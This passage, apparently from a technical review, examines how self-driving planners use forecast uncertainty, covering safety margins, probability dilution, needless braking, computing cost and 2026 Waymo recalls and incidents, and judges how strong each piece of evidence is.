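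The simple forecasts assume that each vehicle keeps its current speed and rate of steering. The weight ω changes at every step:

ωₜ = 0.25 ωₜ₋₁ + 0.75 × 2 / (1 + exp(d))

Here d is the recent error of MTR's forecasts, weighted by the probability of each path. The published formula also divides this error by the number of paths, so with six paths, a steady error of 3 metres gives d = 0.5, and ω settles at 0.76.

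Ullrich and colleagues ran overtaking, junction and urban scenarios in the CarMaker simulator. Runs continued after a crash, so one run could include several.

| | Without the adjustment (144 runs) | With it (720 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes per run | 1.74 | 1.06 |
| Runs without a crash | 36% | 51% |
| Average progress along the route | 72.6% | 73.0% |

The adjustment reduced crashes by 39% (p = 0.00003) without reducing progress, so it didn't simply make the car wait. But about half the runs still included a crash. ω reflects past errors rather than a posterior over MTR's weights, so, like the CUSUM alarm described earlier, it can respond only after a forecast has begun to fail.

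The reason for the improvement is also unclear. Ullrich and colleagues measured the error over windows of 1 to 30 time steps and found no significant difference in crashes (p = 0.74). Forecasts should have little error after one step, so d should be close to zero and ω close to 1, and the planner should have behaved much like the original. A test with ω fixed would show whether adapting it matters or whether mixing in simple forecasts is enough.

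*Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (2026) uses dropout to measure the epistemic uncertainty of a driving policy, a network that controls the car directly. Across 113,000 simulated episodes, the policy collided, left the road or failed to finish in 1.0% of the tenth of episodes with the lowest uncertainty and 15.0% of the tenth with the highest. During training, the method rewards simulated cars for increasing their neighbours' uncertainty, which creates difficult encounters to learn from.

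This is good evidence that the score ranks situations by difficulty. The paper also reports a calibration error of only 0.014 after converting the score into a probability of failure. Calibration alone is weaker evidence, because a model that gave every episode the average failure rate would also be well calibrated. The test maps were new to the policy, but the experiment doesn't show how the policy would behave on a new type of road. Like RIP, the experiment concerns the car's own driving.

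*Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports a smaller benefit. Its planner generates 128 candidate paths for the car from each set of sensor readings, and a simple safety rule based on these paths raised the driving score by 1.7% on a CARLA benchmark. The spread of samples from one diffusion model doesn't measure how much predictions vary across plausible model weights, so this gain isn't clear evidence that estimating epistemic uncertainty improves driving.

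### Turning uncertainty into distance

A planner can also use an ensemble's uncertainty to decide how much room to leave. Nayak and Eskandarian (2025), in *Prediction uncertainty-aware planning using deep ensembles and constrained trajectory optimisation*, did this for a robot moving among pedestrians. Three networks forecast each pedestrian, and the planner combines their forecasts into one Gaussian whose variance is the sum of the aleatoric and epistemic parts. To keep the collision probability below δ, the robot must stay on one side of a line whose distance from the predicted position, apart from the sizes of the robot and pedestrian, is

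z × √(aleatoric variance + epistemic variance)

For δ = 5%, z is 1.645. If the aleatoric standard deviation is 0.3 metres and the networks agree, the margin is 0.49 metres. If their predictions differ with a standard deviation of 0.4 metres, it grows to 0.82 metres.

In one of their simulations, the robot slowed because it could find no safe path, then moved off once a pedestrian had crossed. They also tested the planner on unfamiliar pedestrian movements in a narrow corridor, but this test was offline, so the pedestrians could not react to the robot.

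Other ways of calculating risk can make a car less cautious as its uncertainty grows. *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty* (2026) calls this probability dilution. Suppose a planned path passes through another vehicle's predicted position, and a collision occurs if the vehicle is within 2 metres of that point.

| Standard deviation of the forecast in each direction (m) | Calculated collision probability |
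|---|---|
| 1 | 86% |
| 5 | 8% |
| 10 | 2% |

A planner with a limit of 5% would reject the path in the first two cases and accept it in the third, when it has the least information about the vehicle. A posterior that widens the forecast at an unfamiliar roundabout could therefore make the car drive into the area where the forecast is most uncertain. Nayak and Eskandarian's margin avoids this because it always grows with the standard deviation. With a standard deviation of 10 metres, however, the margin would be over 16 metres wide, and the robot might never move.

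Huang and Jafari avoid dilution in another way. Their risk score is the forecast's density at the car's position divided by its density at the centre, so the score is always 1 at the centre. At a point 5 metres from the centre, it rises from 0.000004 to 0.61 when the standard deviation grows from 1 to 5 metres. Greater uncertainty therefore increases the calculated risk, although the score is no longer a collision probability.

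The paper concludes that its planner drives better than humans. The comparison covers only two vehicles, with the rest of the traffic replayed from recordings, and it uses the planner's own risk score to judge both the planner and the human drivers. It therefore shows that the planner reduces its own estimate of risk, which is weak evidence of safer driving.

### False alarms, needless braking and computing time

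In the self-play study, 85% of episodes in the most uncertain tenth ended without a failure. If a car braked in every episode in that tenth, most of the braking would be unnecessary. How much this matters depends on how hard the car brakes and what is behind it.

*Mosaic* (2026) is a planner that makes an emergency stop if all its other plans fail safety checks. It doesn't use an uncertainty score to trigger the stop. It brakes at 8 metres per second squared, about twice the nuPlan benchmark's comfort limit of 4.05. From 10 metres per second, the car stops in 6 metres instead of 12. A driver following at that speed who needs 1.5 seconds to react travels 15 metres before braking. If that driver then brakes at the comfortable rate, they need a gap of 15 metres to avoid a collision when the car in front also brakes comfortably, and 21 metres when it makes an emergency stop.

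A car can also be too cautious even when no alarm has gone off. According to *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty*, many planners that limit collision probability are overly conservative and collide far less often than their limit allows. In the extreme case, called the freezing robot problem, a robot stops because its planner rates every path as too risky. The paper also says that nobody has systematically checked whether planners' collision probabilities match the collision rates in closed-loop driving.

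*The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning* (2026) gives an example in which wider forecasts made driving worse. It tested the same type of planner on nuPlan with three forecasters, each predicting eight seconds ahead: Trajectron++; HAICU, which accounts for uncertainty about what kind of object it is tracking; and a model that assumes constant velocity.

| | Trajectron++ | HAICU | Constant velocity |
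|---|---|---|---|
| Progress | 0.43 ± 0.11 | 0.68 ± 0.08 | 0.77 ± 0.07 |
| Time to collision (s) | 1.19 ± 0.40 | 2.52 ± 0.65 | 1.69 ± 0.75 |
| Overall driving score | 0.55 ± 0.06 | 0.79 ± 0.04 | 0.72 ± 0.04 |

Trajectron++'s forecasts had much higher entropy than HAICU's (4.61 against 2.74). With Trajectron++, the car made less progress and came closer to collisions, so its extra caution didn't make it safer. With three-second forecasts, the car made the most progress with Trajectron++, which suggests that the long horizon caused the poor results. However, the forecasters differ in more than their entropy, and none of this uncertainty comes from a distribution over the models' weights.

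Computing time is another drawback of RIP, because it has to evaluate every network repeatedly as it adjusts a path. Filos and colleagues made planning 20 times faster by choosing from 64 fixed paths, with no loss of performance on familiar roads. The faster method was not useful on unfamiliar roads, so the car would need the slower one where time might be short. At 10 metres per second, the car travels another metre for each extra tenth of a second it takes to respond.

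### Recalls and incidents on public roads

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, issued several safety recalls in 2026. Most of the recall notices, published by the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), describe a problem with the car's response to the road itself rather than its prediction of what another road user would do.

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car entered a flooded lane in San Antonio, on a road with a 40 mph limit. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because, according to NHTSA's recall report, their software could slow the car and then let it drive into standing water on faster roads (quoted in the Los Angeles Times, *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars*, 2026). IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* (2026) cites NHTSA's letter of 11 May as saying that the software had been able to recognise the hazard.

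In this failure, the software detected the water and slowed down, but it lacked a rule or plan that made the car stop. Better detection of unfamiliar scenes therefore might not have helped, and predicting another road user's path played no reported part. Waymo added weather restrictions and changed its maps on the day of the incident, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026).

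Waymo issued another recall after cars drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall* (2026), citing NHTSA, reports at least 13 incidents, six in Phoenix and seven in San Francisco. The recall covered 3,871 vehicles, and Waymo kept its cars off freeways while it worked on software to detect and avoid the zones.

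A November recall of 4,488 vehicles involved the same problem. *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026) reports that cars entered closed freeway lanes 11 times and that Waymo's filing with NHTSA included no final fix. The reported failure was in deciding where the car itself should go, although roadworks are a standard example of an unfamiliar layout. The planner could have taken a closed ramp even if the forecaster had predicted every nearby vehicle's path correctly.

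*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describes a second defect in the same fleet, where cars did not stay stopped for police hand signals. The cars may have failed to recognise the gesture, or recognised it and made a faulty decision. They could conceivably also have mispredicted the officer's movements, but the reported defect doesn't establish that.

Forecasting is more directly relevant to a collision in January 2026, when a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica. The child had run across the street from behind a double-parked SUV. Waymo says the car detected the child immediately and braked from 17 mph to less than 6 mph before contact, and that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at a higher speed. IBTimes UK reports minor injuries and an investigation.

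A forecaster that relies on past motion can't predict the path of a child hidden behind an SUV, whatever distribution it places over its weights, because it has no track for the child until perception detects them. A planner could still slow down near schools and parked cars in case someone appears. Waymo's account describes the detection and the braking, but doesn't establish whether the car had allowed for a hidden pedestrian or whether a forecast was wrong once the child came into view.

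IBTimes UK also mentions complaints that Waymo cars had failed to yield to school buses in Austin. During power outages in San Francisco in December, robotaxis stopped in traffic and caused gridlock. The account attributes neither problem to forecasting. But the gridlock shows that stopping is not always a good response to a difficult situation, because many cars can meet the same situation at once and block the road.

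Recalls are a biased sample of failures because they cover only defects that a company or regulator has identified as safety risks. A bad forecast that only makes a car brake unnecessarily may never appear in one, so the absence of forecasting failures from recall reports is weak evidence that forecasts are reliable. Waymo's overall record doesn't isolate the forecaster's contribution either. The company says that, over 170 million driverless miles, its cars were 13 times safer than human drivers in crashes involving pedestrians, but that figure also reflects perception, planning and the choice of where to operate.

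### What developers have published about their forecasters

Waymo's researchers have published several forecasters, including MotionDiffuser and MultiPath, which uses a single set of weights. The papers describe research models evaluated on recorded driving. They don't establish which forecaster Waymo's robotaxis use or how the robotaxis' planner responds to an uncertain forecast.

Other companies have contributed to research on epistemic uncertainty. Yandex supplied the recordings for Shifts, and several of Distelzweig's co-authors work at Bosch. Their study leaves connecting the forecasts to a planner for future work, so its results apply only to the forecasts, not to the performance of a car in service.

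Neither the accounts of the flood recall nor Motor1's account of the construction-zone recall includes forecast probabilities or uncertainty scores. To establish whether forecasting contributed to an incident, an investigator would need the car's earlier forecasts, the paths the other road users then took, and the planner's response. For the Santa Monica collision, those records could show whether the car assigned any probability to a pedestrian emerging from behind the SUV, and whether it chose its speed accordingly.
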